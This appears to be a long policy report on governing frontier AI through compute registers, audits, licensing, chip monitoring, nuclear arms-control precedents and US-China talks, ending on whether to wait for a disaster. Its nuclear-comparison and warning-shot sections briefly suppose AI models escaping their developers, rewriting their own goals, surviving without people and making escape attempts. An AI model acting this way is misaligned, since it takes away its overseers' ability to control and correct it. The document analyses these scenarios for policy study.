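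By an estimate the review cites, leading chip companies could take 18 months to four years to build on-chip mechanisms, and the new chips could take another four years to become common enough. On that timeline, if work began in January 2027, a useful share of the world's chips would have these mechanisms between mid-2032 and early 2035. The UN board found that expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility.

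The ratings come from one author's reading of other people's research, not from tests of the devices, and where sources disagreed he chose the more cautious rating. His rating for location checks looks about right so far, because he called the software version near-term in April and Nvidia had announced a product of that kind by early December.

National regulators could manage with weaker devices than a treaty would need. Most companies would only try to change a chip's software or rearrange their work to avoid a rule, and ordinary security features can make that more expensive than complying. But a government could open chips in a specialised laboratory or plant a flaw during manufacturing, so a treaty would need devices that at least leave evidence of tampering. The time to build them may also be limited, because governments can require new features most easily while few companies make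 advanced chips.

### Who would do the auditing

The companies that signed the White House accord are supposed to hire external auditors by 31 December. They have also agreed to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January, and aim to have a board committee review their compliance by then (CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026)). I know of no reliable count of the people qualified to do this work, but the number needed is probably not very large. If six companies each released four frontier models a year, and ten people spent three months on each model, the reviews would take 60 full-time evaluators. These figures are guesses, and monitoring internal use could easily double the total.

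Sixty people is a small profession compared with accountancy, but almost everyone with the right experience has worked for a frontier developer or hopes to. An evaluator who might want a job there next year has a reason to avoid a harsh finding. Excluding everyone with that background would leave regulators with people who don't understand how companies train models. It would be more sensible to hire people with industry experience, require them to sell their shares in the companies, and bar them from judging a former employer or joining a company they have recently reviewed.

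Auditing firms also depend on the companies for money and access. AP points out that developers can limit what outside evaluators see and can stop using them. ARI's letter to the Senate similarly complained that voluntary transparency goes only as far as the companies allow. Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That helps only if an evaluator is willing to conclude that the risk is imminent. INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, at least had the backing of a regulator that could shut plants down.

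Having the government choose the auditors and charge developers for them would help, but the FDA's experience suggests that it wouldn't fully solve the problem. Drug companies have paid the agency fees since 1992, and in return it has promised to meet review deadlines. The money let the FDA hire more reviewers, but critics have long argued that it makes the agency treat companies as customers. A fee based on training compute, owed whatever the auditors found, would reduce this risk but not remove it.

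Government testers would still be useful even if private auditors did most of the work. They could repeat a sample of the audits, and they can see classified information about weapons that private firms can't. Logan Koepke of the non-profit Upturn told AP that the government testers' role is currently unclear, because the administration is encouraging companies to set up their own evaluations and hire outside evaluators.

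### How long it takes to start

The draft SAFE AI Act delays most duties by 18 months, the newsletter Transformer reported. In that time, the developer in the example could complete seven consecutive 70-day runs. The delay isn't unreasonable for a new licensing office, which has to hire staff, propose rules, answer comments and agree on tests. The EU needed two years after its AI Act entered into force before the Commission's enforcement powers began, even though it already had a large civil service.

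Some duties need less preparation than others. Officials could start receiving notices within about three months, since Biden's survey of developers began that soon after his order. Audits could begin within a year if evaluators had access and a provisional set of tests. Approving training runs might need the full 18 months. If a law staggered these dates, officials would learn about the next large runs long before they had to approve one. Without a law, the administration can move even faster, but it can compel companies to do less. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the White House's new force told AI companies to report incidents by mid-October, within two weeks of Trump naming its head.

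Opening a licensing office before it is ready could be worse than opening it late. If Congress gave CAISI the power to refuse licenses starting next month, its few testers would have to handle finished models, planned training runs and lawyers' objections all at once. They would probably approve nearly everything, and the companies could then cite those approvals as evidence of safety.

### What governments could prepare now

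A register of large clusters would be among the cheapest preparations. Data centres are few and hard to hide, and BIS already has a draft rule from 2024. Biden's order covered clusters capable of 10^20 operations per second. The 100,000 H100s in the example reach only 9.9 × 10^19 by the Commission's figure for their peak speed, so a new register should probably start lower. *Hardware-Level Governance* estimates that a network of several dozen servers that could check the locations of exported chips would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The Megaspeed scandal has already helped move Congress towards requiring such checks.

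Regular reporting would give officials practice with the compute arithmetic before much depended on it. BIS and CAISI could also draft the forms, tests and rules for a licence without putting them into force. They might rehearse a review with a volunteer company, using a model it had already trained, and publish how long each step took. They would then have a finished proposal when what Kingdon calls a policy window opened. This preparation would cost a few million dollars, less than the example developer spends on its chips in a day.

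Emergency powers are easy to draft, but they are also the easiest of these preparations to abuse. Congress could define the danger that justifies an order, limit the order to a couple of weeks, require written reasons and let a judge end it. The power itself could expire after a few years unless Congress renewed it. After the June order against Anthropic, even people who want the government to be able to stop a dangerous model have reason to support such limits.

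Opponents can reasonably see a register as the first step towards licensing, because some supporters hope it will be. But without a register, a government might respond to a disaster by shutting down every large data centre it could find, including those that run hospitals' software. Companies that dislike licensing might still want a register so that officials know which data centre to contact.

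### Privacy and trade secrets

Researchers who favour compute governance have raised some of the strongest objections to it. Sastry and colleagues warned that a corrupt or oppressive government could misuse a chip register, and Heim and colleagues warned that intrusive monitoring could infringe civil liberties. Officials who can see who rents compute and can cut off their access could use that power against a political opponent or an academic critic. Large companies could also try to shape the rules so that universities and small firms struggle to get chips.

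The privacy problem grows as the threshold falls. At 10^26 FLOP, the customers are a handful of corporations, and the records would include almost no private individuals. If governments lowered the threshold as algorithms improved, identity checks would reach thousands of researchers and small businesses. A law could limit this by covering only large runs, collecting only chip-hours and identities, setting a date for deleting the records, and forbidding officials to use them for other purposes. European privacy law might also stop cloud companies from sending some customer data to American regulators.

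Companies worry more about their secrets. Even basic facts such as the size of a cluster can reveal a developer's plans to its rivals, and a central register would attract spies. Confidential computing, a feature of recent chips that seals off part of the processor, could help with testing. The developer supplies its model and the evaluator supplies secret questions, both sides check the code that will run, and each learns only the final score. The UN board says some forms of this are already possible, but probably not secure against every government. According to *Hardware-Level Governance*, current versions also work on only one chip at a time, too few for a frontier training run.

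Confidentiality can protect officials from scrutiny as well as protect companies' secrets. The administration increasingly treats the safety of models as a matter of national security, and Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told AP that decisions of such public consequence "should be explained and rationalized in the public eye". A regulator could publish which models it had reviewed, which tests it had used and why it had approved or refused each model, while withholding details that would help a thief or a rival. Without this information, outsiders could not tell whether a decision reflected careful review or bias for or against a company.

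## Agreement between rival powers: nuclear controls, the United States and China

A government can make its own developers report training runs or test their models, whatever other countries do. Requiring permission to train (level 3) is riskier, because a long delay could let a foreign company catch up. Under verified limits (level 4), a country gives up models it could have built, which achieves little if a rival builds them instead. Barnett (2026) concludes in *The Closing Window* that almost any lasting restraint requires countries to check on one another. He adds that governments relying mainly on reporting or legal liability have less use for such close monitoring.

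### How sure a state would have to be

An invented example shows how much proof a government might want. Two rivals can each keep or break a limit on training. Higher numbers mean a better result for one of the rivals.

| | The rival keeps the limit | The rival breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| This state keeps the limit | 3 | −4 |
| This state breaks it | 2 | 1 |

This state's best outcome is that both sides keep the limit, and its worst is keeping it alone. If p is the chance that its rival complies, the expected payoff is 3p − 4(1 − p) for keeping the limit and 2p + (1 − p) for breaking it. Keeping it is better only when p is above 5/6, so the state has to be about 83% sure that its rival will comply.

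A disaster could move that figure in either direction. If an accident convinced the state that a race endangered its own people, the 1 in the table might fall to −2, and the state would need to be only 67% sure. If the disaster mainly showed how much power the technology gives its owner, the −4 might become −10, and the state would need to be 92% sure. Some governments might prefer to cheat even when the rival complies, in which case inspections could help only by making cheating likely to fail.

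### Hiroshima and the Baruch Plan

The atomic bombs that the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed more than 100,000 people, and nobody doubted the cause. If a disaster were enough to make rival powers limit a technology, they should have limited nuclear weapons then. The United States had a detailed proposal for nuclear controls within about seven months, and governments could negotiate at the new United Nations.

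Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a version of it to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. An international authority would own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities and inspect the rest. No country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Countries would ban the bomb first, destroy existing stocks within three months of the treaty taking effect, and work out the controls separately.

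Each government was asking the other to go first. At the end of December, ten of the commission's twelve members backed the American approach, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still needed Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union never gave it.

The bombings had made nuclear weapons more attractive to the Soviet leadership. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin set up a special committee to speed up the Soviet bomb project, which succeeded in 1949. Baruch's plan would have required him to open his country to inspectors while only the Americans knew how to build a bomb. The bombings are an example of a disaster that makes falling behind more dangerous, and a strong counterexample to the earlier finding that disasters tend to lead to rules when a draft is ready.

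Hiroshima differs from most imagined AI disasters because a government caused it on purpose and the weapon worked as intended. If a model escaped its developer and harmed the developer's own country, rivals would have less reason to want one like it. The closer nuclear parallel would be Chernobyl, which led to reporting duties but no limits. If a country used AI to cripple an enemy's army, its rivals would probably react much more as Stalin did to Hiroshima.

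Governments created the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) because their interests had changed, even though there had been no new disaster. By the end of 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had the bomb, so American secrecy had failed. President Eisenhower proposed an agency that would help countries use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and it began work in 1957. Countries that accepted its help had to allow inspections to show that they were not using that help to make weapons. The agency placed no limit on American or Soviet arsenals, which made it much easier for both governments to join.

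### From the missile crisis to limits on missiles

In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was putting nuclear missiles in Cuba. For almost two weeks the two countries were close to war, and messages between their leaders could take many hours to arrive. Very few people died, so by the definitions used here the crisis was a warning shot. Both leaders saw that they might lose control of events and destroy their own countries.

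Two agreements followed the Cuban missile crisis within a year. In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a memorandum setting up the "hotline", a direct communications link between Washington and Moscow. In August they and Britain signed a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The crisis made a test ban more urgent, but negotiators had been discussing one since 1958, and the public was already worried about radioactive fallout.

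The treaty allowed underground tests because governments couldn't agree on how to check for them. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets had offered three at most. Tests in the air were easier to detect from abroad. Fear of war therefore led to a ban on the tests that were easier to detect, but not to agreement on the inspections that a complete ban would have needed.

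The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 owed more to the spread of the bomb. President Kennedy said in 1963 that there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975, and China tested its first bomb the following year. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep nuclear weapons away from other countries, including each other's allies. Under the treaty, countries without the bomb promised not to get one and accepted IAEA inspections of their civilian nuclear material. In return they kept the right to use nuclear energy. The five recognised nuclear powers promised only to negotiate in good faith about disarmament.

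A better precedent for level 4 is the May 1972 agreement that froze the number of American and Soviet long-range missile launchers for five years. By then the Soviet Union had roughly caught up, so a freeze would no longer leave it permanently behind. Both countries could also count missile silos by satellite, and each promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. They did not agree to regular inspections of missile bases until a 1987 treaty.

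Rivals can evidently accept verified limits on important weapons without a fresh disaster, since no one had used a nuclear weapon in war for 27 years before the freeze. Someone who thinks a disaster is strictly necessary could reply that Hiroshima and Nagasaki were that disaster, and we can't rule this out from the historical record. But such a long delay gives little reason to expect an AI disaster to lead to verified limits in time to matter.

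### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had joined the NPT and accepted IAEA inspections. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council gave inspectors much wider powers, and they found a large secret programme to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a site that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly. On those visits, they checked the nuclear material that Iraq declared, and Iraq had not declared this programme.

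No Iraqi nuclear weapon had harmed anyone, but governments now knew that a country could pass inspections while building one. Problems with North Korea's declarations soon added to the concern. In May 1997 the IAEA's board approved a model for a stronger agreement, the Additional Protocol. Countries that accept it give the agency information about uranium mines, research and the manufacture of enrichment equipment. Inspectors can also visit more places at short notice and take samples to look for traces of undeclared work.

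These changes took six years, although the agency already existed and most governments agreed on what had gone wrong. Each country also decides for itself whether to adopt the protocol. An AI agreement that checked only the data centres a government declared could fail as the old inspections did in Iraq. To avoid that, inspectors would need the right to visit undeclared sites.

### Chips compared with uranium

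Advocates of compute governance often compare AI chips with the uranium in nuclear weapons. The comparison holds for the supply of chips and the size of the sites, but it is much weaker for how people use the chips.

| | Uranium | AI chips | Easier to control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers | 6 to 59 makers of each controlled nuclear item | 1 to 3 firms at many steps | Chips |
| Sites | Enrichment plants, some of them underground | Very large data centres for frontier runs | Chips, at frontier scale |
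| Civilian use | Most reactor fuel is below 5% enrichment, bombs usually about 90% | The same chips can train models and serve users | Uranium |
| Amount needed | About 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched form, by the IAEA's planning figure | Falls as algorithms improve | Uranium |
| Copying the result | Each bomb needs new material | A trained model is a file | Uranium |
| Traces | Tiny particles that can last for years | Logs that a developer can delete or forge | Uranium |

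Belfield predicted in 2024 that a frontier training run in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts of power, about as much as a city of a million people uses. A run that size would be hard to hide. Chips also go out of date, so a country that could not get new ones would gradually fall behind, whereas stored plutonium remains usable for decades.

He proposes two institutions modelled on nuclear controls. An International AI Agency would promote research and the sharing of benefits, and check that member countries regulated their frontier developers properly. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, only countries the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. This copies the bargain in the NPT, in which countries accept inspections in return for access to civilian technology. The plan depends on countries needing imported chips, and China is trying to make its own. Sastry and colleagues list this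 kind of decoupling among the risks of compute controls, because a country that others can cut off has a reason to build a separate supply.

Algorithmic progress is probably the most serious difference. The amount of uranium a given bomb design needs depends on physics, but Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given AI capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a dangerous capability takes 10^26 FLOP today, it would take less than 10^24 in a little over four years at the slower rate, or in about 13 months at the faster one. Governments would have to keep lowering the treaty's threshold or restrict the research that makes training more efficient.

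Barnett notes that a model needing 10,000 or even 100,000 GPUs to train might run on a single cluster of only a few. Models are also easy to copy, since the parameters of the largest openly published ones take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary portable drive. A country that deleted a dangerous model would have no way to prove to its rival that no copy was left. A limit on training therefore works best before anyone has built the dangerous model. If governments waited for such a model to cause a disaster, they would also have to control the much smaller clusters that could run it.

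### A treaty to stop superintelligence

The most detailed recent plan is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025). It would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, one twentieth of the compute used for GPT-4, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP. An executive council of the United States and China would run the agreement, and other countries could join.

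Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored data centre. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. At half their peak speed they would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP, so one small hidden cluster would not threaten the ban. But it could reach 10^22 FLOP in about 15 days, so a hundred such clusters working together could reach 10^24 in the same time if someone solved the problems of training across many sites. The chips would cost about $50 million, which is a small sum for a government that wanted to cheat.

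Barnett, whose analysis builds on this plan, explains that companies could keep running existing models. Governments would track new chips from the factory to monitored sites, where inspectors would check that nobody used them for forbidden training. If the monitoring technology proved unreliable, a country could switch off its chips and let the rival's inspectors confirm that the chips had no power. That would be fairly easy to check, but people could no longer use those chips for other purposes.

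The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, using interviews and whistleblower protections to check compliance. Barnett thinks this could work partly because few people can advance frontier AI, so a government would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret project unnoticed. Inspectors would learn much less from interviews if AI systems were doing the research. They would also have trouble inspecting military data centres, because neither government would want to open them, even though a compliant country would still need to prove that it was not breaking the agreement there.

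The plan has the same weakness as Baruch's, because the country in the lead would be asking its rival to accept a freeze. If American companies have the best models on the day training stops, they can keep selling and using them while Chinese companies are barred from training models as good. China might want access to those models or some other compensation. American companies would object too, since they could not train replacements even for products they already sell.

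Punishing violations is also difficult. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* compares a limit on compute with taxation, in which a law defines what people owe, employers withhold it from wages and auditors look for evasion. No authority could enforce a limit on the United States or China in that way. If one country broke the agreement, the other could impose sanctions or resume its own training, but either response might end the agreement.

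### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have discussed AI several times but have announced no limit on training. In November 2024, President Biden and China's leader, Xi Jinping, agreed that people must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. President Trump and Xi discussed guardrails for AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

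The summer's incidents had become public by the time US and Chinese officials met again in September. They held a first dialogue on AI during trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Xi visited Washington later that month, both governments said they would hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two sides, although the White House calls the subject "super intelligence" and China's government calls it AI.

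On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, and that he wanted their dialogue to prevent misunderstandings. He also warned against illusions about the two countries' differences, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). Six days later, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips.

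Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Back in Washington the next day, Trump said they had agreed on "joint guardrails", but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details or timetable. This was a change for Trump, who had argued that regulation would help China win the race. He was also under pressure at home from a series of technology outages, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director.

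Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed at their meeting that AI should not launch major military operations without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). No written statement from the talks included this agreement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). China's state news agency quoted Xi only as saying that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the arrangement (TechRadar, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

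By December the status of the dialogue and the incident channel was unclear. Free Press Journal's *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* relays a report that Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, did not seem to have held a follow-up meeting on them in Shenzhen. Washington and Moscow had their hotline working about ten weeks after they signed the memorandum, and roughly as much time has passed since the AI channel was announced. Trump and Xi may discuss it again in December in Miami, at the summit of the G20 group of large economies.

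A working channel would be a reporting arrangement between states, close to level 1, and exchanges about testing could help each country with level 2. The governments agreed to both in principle without a disaster. Neither step requires them to reveal where their chips are or to stop training anything, so the talks are weak evidence of whether they would accept level 4.

### China's rules and stated position

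Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. This is close to permission before release (level 3), and China introduced it less than nine months after ChatGPT appeared, without a disaster having happened first. But officials mainly want to control what chatbots tell people, and the rule does not depend on training compute.

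China has rules for recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, but no comprehensive AI law. The government confirmed in May 2026 that it was speeding up work on one, Free Press Journal reports. An earlier draft of such a law used a compute threshold, according to Belfield, so the idea is familiar in China. A domestic threshold would give Chinese officials practice in collecting the figures that an international agreement would need.

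China's government publicly says AI should develop openly, with wide international participation. In June 2026 its foreign ministry cited China's Global AI Governance Initiative and its proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). In November it warned against closed blocs (UA.News' *China urges against blocs in AI development*). These statements fit badly with an agreement like the NPT, in which a few powerful countries decide who else may have the technology. They also serve China's interests, since American chip controls are the most important restriction it faces.

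Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson warned against "fear-mongering" when American executives called for slower AI development in September. Several senior experts at a forum in Hong Kong were similarly sceptical. Gao Wen, who sits on a national advisory committee on AI, said that "development is paramount", but he accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. Gong Ke, who heads a research institute on AI strategy, wanted compulsory incident reporting and suggested that the two countries agree on what counts as an AI accident. These experts don't speak for the government, but their positions suggest that a narrow agreement on incidents or self-improving systems has a better chance than a general limit on compute.

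### How a treaty could fail after China signed it

China's leaders could sign a treaty sincerely and still have trouble enforcing it. Many Western proposals rely on an independent national regulator. *A Narrow Path*, a plan by the campaign group ControlAI for a 20-year ban on the most powerful models, would let such regulators stop training runs and close companies. In a one-party state, a regulator can't easily resist the party leadership or a company it favours. Inspectors would do better to ask whether Chinese officials were competent and whether outsiders could check their work than whether the regulator was independent. China's civil nuclear industry offers an example to follow, because the IAEA inspects some of its facilities even though the Chinese agencies involved answer to party-led ministries.

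Local governments would be another weak point. Beijing rewards local officials for growth and investment, and a successful AI company brings both. Under the national air pollution plan of 2013 to 2017, officials in Hebei and Shandong provinces under-reported emissions and disabled monitoring equipment to protect local factories. They changed their behavior only after the central government sent its own inspectors. An AI treaty might need central inspection teams from the start, and foreign inspectors might be more welcome if the treaty presented some of their work as training and technical help.

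Companies could also deceive their own government. A developer might train several parts of a model, each below the threshold, on chips bought through unofficial channels, then combine them. Chinese technology firms work on thin margins in a very competitive market, and few have internal oversight strong enough to stop this. American developers would face some of the same temptations, so cloud records and surprise inspections would be useful in both countries.

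A deliberate decision by China's government to leave a treaty would be the hardest failure to prevent. China has more reason to comply while it needs foreign chips. Bessent thinks China's chip industry is probably many years behind, though he has an interest in saying so. If the industry catches up, the threat of losing imports will have less effect. The treaty could offer benefits that grow over time, such as shared access to the best approved models, and inspectors could give early warning if China prepared to leave.

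China would have similar doubts about the United States. Two thirds of the senators voting would have to approve a formal treaty. A president could instead make an executive agreement without them, but a successor could abandon it, much as Trump revoked Biden's reporting order on his first day. VOA reports that Trump has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. A Chinese negotiator might reasonably ask for a commitment that Congress had written into law.

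## Whether to wait for a disaster

No government requires developers to get permission before training a large model within its borders, and no rival countries have agreed to a verified limit on training. Some people who want such rules have concluded that only a disaster would produce them. If so, advocates should mainly prepare for the aftermath, but if rules could be adopted without a disaster, governments that wait for one could lose the chance to act at all.

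### The case that nothing less would do

*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), published by the London think tank Chatham House, makes the fullest version of this argument. It covers binding international rules, so its evidence is mostly about level 4. It argues that each of the main parties has a reason to refuse such rules. The United States can regulate its own companies without a treaty, so it would gain little from one. China can't accept outsiders examining its companies' models and training methods. Smaller countries depend on American or Chinese technology and worry more about losing access to it than about safety. Regulators are also badly outmatched. The paper notes that Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million over two years, less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

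Unlike a better-run summit, a crisis might remove some of these reasons, because leaders would have to decide quickly and would find it much harder to defend a veto. After the financial crisis of 2007–08, governments created the Financial Stability Board and agreed on stricter capital rules for banks, although experts had understood many of the risks for years.

American politics also gives the argument some support at level 3. California and New York dropped their bans on unreasonably risky releases, few people vote on AI, and the incidents of 2026 had produced no federal statute by early December. At least one AI executive apparently agrees. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told NDTV that the head of a leading company had called a Chernobyl-scale disaster the best case, because it would get governments to regulate. Russell explains in Noema's *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*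 that the executive was comparing this with a future in which governments never step in. The remark is anonymous and second-hand, and the belief is convenient for someone who intends to keep building AI.

The historical evidence is weaker than the political argument. Wilkinson and colleagues study three cases in detail: the financial crisis, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and COVID-19. All three begin with a crisis, so they can't show what governments do without one. The Montreal Protocol and Britain's embryo law are counterexamples, though neither restricted something that rival armies wanted. Wilkinson and colleagues also published in March 2026, when they thought competition had stalled international discussions. Six months later, without a disaster, Washington and Beijing agreed in principle to set up a channel for AI incidents. This is far short of a treaty, but it is more than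 the paper's argument would suggest.

Some campaigners reply that AI also differs from drugs or aircraft in who is at risk. Legislators could wait for a poisoning before acting because they were unlikely to be among the victims. If they came to believe that AI might kill everyone, they would treat it more like the threat of a war. Persuading them is difficult, since people often change their minds about a danger only when they see or feel it.

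### Eight conditions for an effective warning shot

A shock might not produce strict rules, even if they can't be adopted without one. In 2026, researchers who favour a halt to frontier AI development listed eight conditions that a warning shot would have to meet to lead to effective limits.

| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Likely | An event of this kind has a real chance of happening |
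| Timely | It happens while governments can still prevent something worse |
| Visceral | People feel or see the harm, instead of reading about it in a technical report |
| Sudden | The harm arrives quickly enough that people don't get used to it |
| Unexpected | It goes well beyond what people already thought possible |
| Attributed to AI | The public and officials believe that AI was an important cause |
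| Backlash | People want less AI development afterwards, not more |
| Response available | Well-placed advocates have a worked-out policy ready |

The last condition is the same as Kingdon's requirement of a finished proposal. The researchers left it out when they compared types of event because it depends on preparation rather than on the event.

An engineered pandemic would be visceral, sudden and, for most people, unexpected, but it would be hard to prove that AI had played a part. Scientists still disagree about where COVID-19 came from, and a virus might carry no sign that its maker had used AI. The company whose model had helped could search its records, but only if it had kept them and wanted to know. A careful criminal would divide the work among several accounts, or download a model and run it privately. Backlash against AI might also be weak, because governments would be using it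 to fight the disease. A severe pandemic could also keep officials too busy to regulate AI while companies kept developing it.

Most military uses of AI are less likely to prompt oversight. Commanders who use AI to find targets faster regard it as a success, much of the evidence is secret, and armies have adopted the technology gradually. Better drone software would probably alarm only the governments that lacked it, and they would want to catch up. Footage of armed robots controlling a crowd would shock far more people, but they might blame the police or the manufacturer rather than the companies that train frontier models. Robots used in war can even make AI more popular. Ukraine's General Staff credits robots with reducing casualties by up to 30%.

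A cyberattack on power, water or fuel supplies looks more likely to prompt oversight. Such attacks have already happened without AI, and investigators can sometimes recognise an AI agent because it works faster than any person could. Whether people notice depends on how much the attack disrupts their lives. In 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 230,000 Ukrainians for a few hours, but few people outside the security profession remember it. The Colonial Pipeline attack caused no physical damage, but millions of Americans remember the queues for petrol. However, people have expected AI hacking for years, and attacks could get worse so gradually that none stands out. Companies would also say that defenders need the best available models, so the backlash might lead to more spending on AI.

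The researchers conclude that there may be no warning shot that leads to an adequate response. They want a halt now, which gives them a reason to be pessimistic about waiting. Their judgments rest more on argument than on data, and they count a response as adequate only if it is strong enough to prevent a catastrophe. A reporting rule (level 1) could pass with much less backlash against AI. The Hugging Face attack, for example, was easy to attribute to AI, and stronger bills followed even though hardly anyone outside the industry felt it.

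*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, a book that calls for a halt, gives another reason to expect the wrong response. It argues that a disaster people survive would almost certainly involve a much weaker model than the ones the book warns about. If a terrorist tricked a model into helping with a weapon, companies could say that a more intelligent model would have seen through the trick. COVID-19 did not lead to a worldwide ban on experiments that make viruses more dangerous, although many experts thought a laboratory leak was possible.

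The same supplement describes how, after the attacks of September 2001, the United States overthrew the government of Iraq, which had little to do with the attacks, because some officials already wanted to. A prepared group can evidently use a disaster to advance its own proposal, even when the connection is weak. Advocates of a limit on training could try this, but so could advocates of a larger military AI programme, who would probably have more allies in government.

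### The odds for one event and for five

An invented illustration shows how these conditions combine. Suppose that an event has already happened, so only the other seven conditions are in doubt. Each holds with a probability of 0.8, independently of the rest. The chance that all seven hold is

0.8^7 = 0.21

If five such events happen, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.21)^5 = 0.69

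A single event is therefore unlikely to lead to oversight even when each condition is likely to hold, but several events seem fairly likely to. This second result depends heavily on the assumption of independence, which is wrong in ways that could make the estimate too high or too low.

Repetition makes events less surprising. Suppose the chance that an event is unexpected starts at 0.8 and halves each time, while everything else stays the same. The fifth event has only about a 1% chance of success, and the chance that any of the five succeeds falls to 36%. A near miss can even reassure people, since nothing terrible happened. The supplement to the book predicts that escape attempts by AI systems wouldn't be news, because each would be only slightly more competent than the last.

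By contrast, preparation can improve several of these odds at once. Investigators could establish AI's role in an event more often if they had access to companies' records. The public would be more likely to blame AI development if it already understood why the models were dangerous, and legislators could respond by adopting a bill that was already written. If preparation raised the probability of each of these three conditions from 0.8 to 0.95, a single event would have a 35% chance of leading to oversight.

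| Assumption | One event succeeds | At least one of five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| All seven conditions at 0.8 | 21% | 69% |
| Surprise halves after each event | 21% for the first, 1% for the fifth | 36% |
| Preparation raises three conditions to 0.95 | 35% | 89% |

These percentages are not forecasts, but they suggest that preparing before the first event is more valuable than preparing before the fifth, when public attention may have faded. The calculation also treats success on the fifth event as equal to success on the first, although by the fifth it might be too late to prevent the worst outcomes.

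### What governments could lose by waiting

Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that favours a halt, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI. He sorts them into four groups and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Group | Difficult or almost impossible to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Control of hardware | Untracked chips; chip production in too many places | Ways of defeating the monitoring of chips |
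| Training thresholds | Better algorithms; new methods; distributed training; failed limits on research | None |
| Dangerous models | Training one; releasing one; releasing one that can survive without people | None |
| Politics | Dependence on AI; a more divided world | Companies' influence; refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Most of what a disaster could change is in the last row. Angry voters might make companies less influential, and frightened governments might let inspectors in. But a disaster would not bring back smuggled chips, make researchers forget a better algorithm or delete every copy of a model. A government that waited for one could therefore become willing to impose limits after it had lost the ability to do so. This is probably the best argument against waiting, but it applies mainly to level 4, because a reporting rule would still work on honest companies.

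The problems also make one another worse. Better algorithms let developers do more with a small number of chips, so each chip that inspectors can't find becomes more dangerous. On Barnett's range for algorithmic progress, 3 to 60 times a year, a dangerous capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would after three years take

10^26 ÷ 3^3 ≈ 4 × 10^24 FLOP at the slower rate

10^26 ÷ 60^3 ≈ 5 × 10^20 FLOP at the faster rate

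At half their peak speed, 10,000 H100s could perform the first amount in about nine days. Outsiders can usually find a site of that size if nobody is hiding it, so enforcing a limit would be harder but still possible. A single H100 could perform the second amount in about 11 days, and no inspector could watch every chip. The faster figure is the top of a very wide range, and nobody knows whether progress could continue at that rate for three years. But a government doesn't need to accept that figure to see that three years of delay might matter a great deal.

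Barnett adds that nobody knows where the points of no return are. Researchers don't know how many untracked chips would be too many, and they can't predict what a model will be able to do before they train it. He concludes that governments should act early. On its own, this reasoning would justify immediate action at any date, since a point of no return might always be close. He avoids that by recommending preparation instead of a halt, mostly registers, testing and talks between governments. But he also suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing instead, which would make universities and start-ups more dependent on the largest companies.

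### Rules made too early, or in a panic

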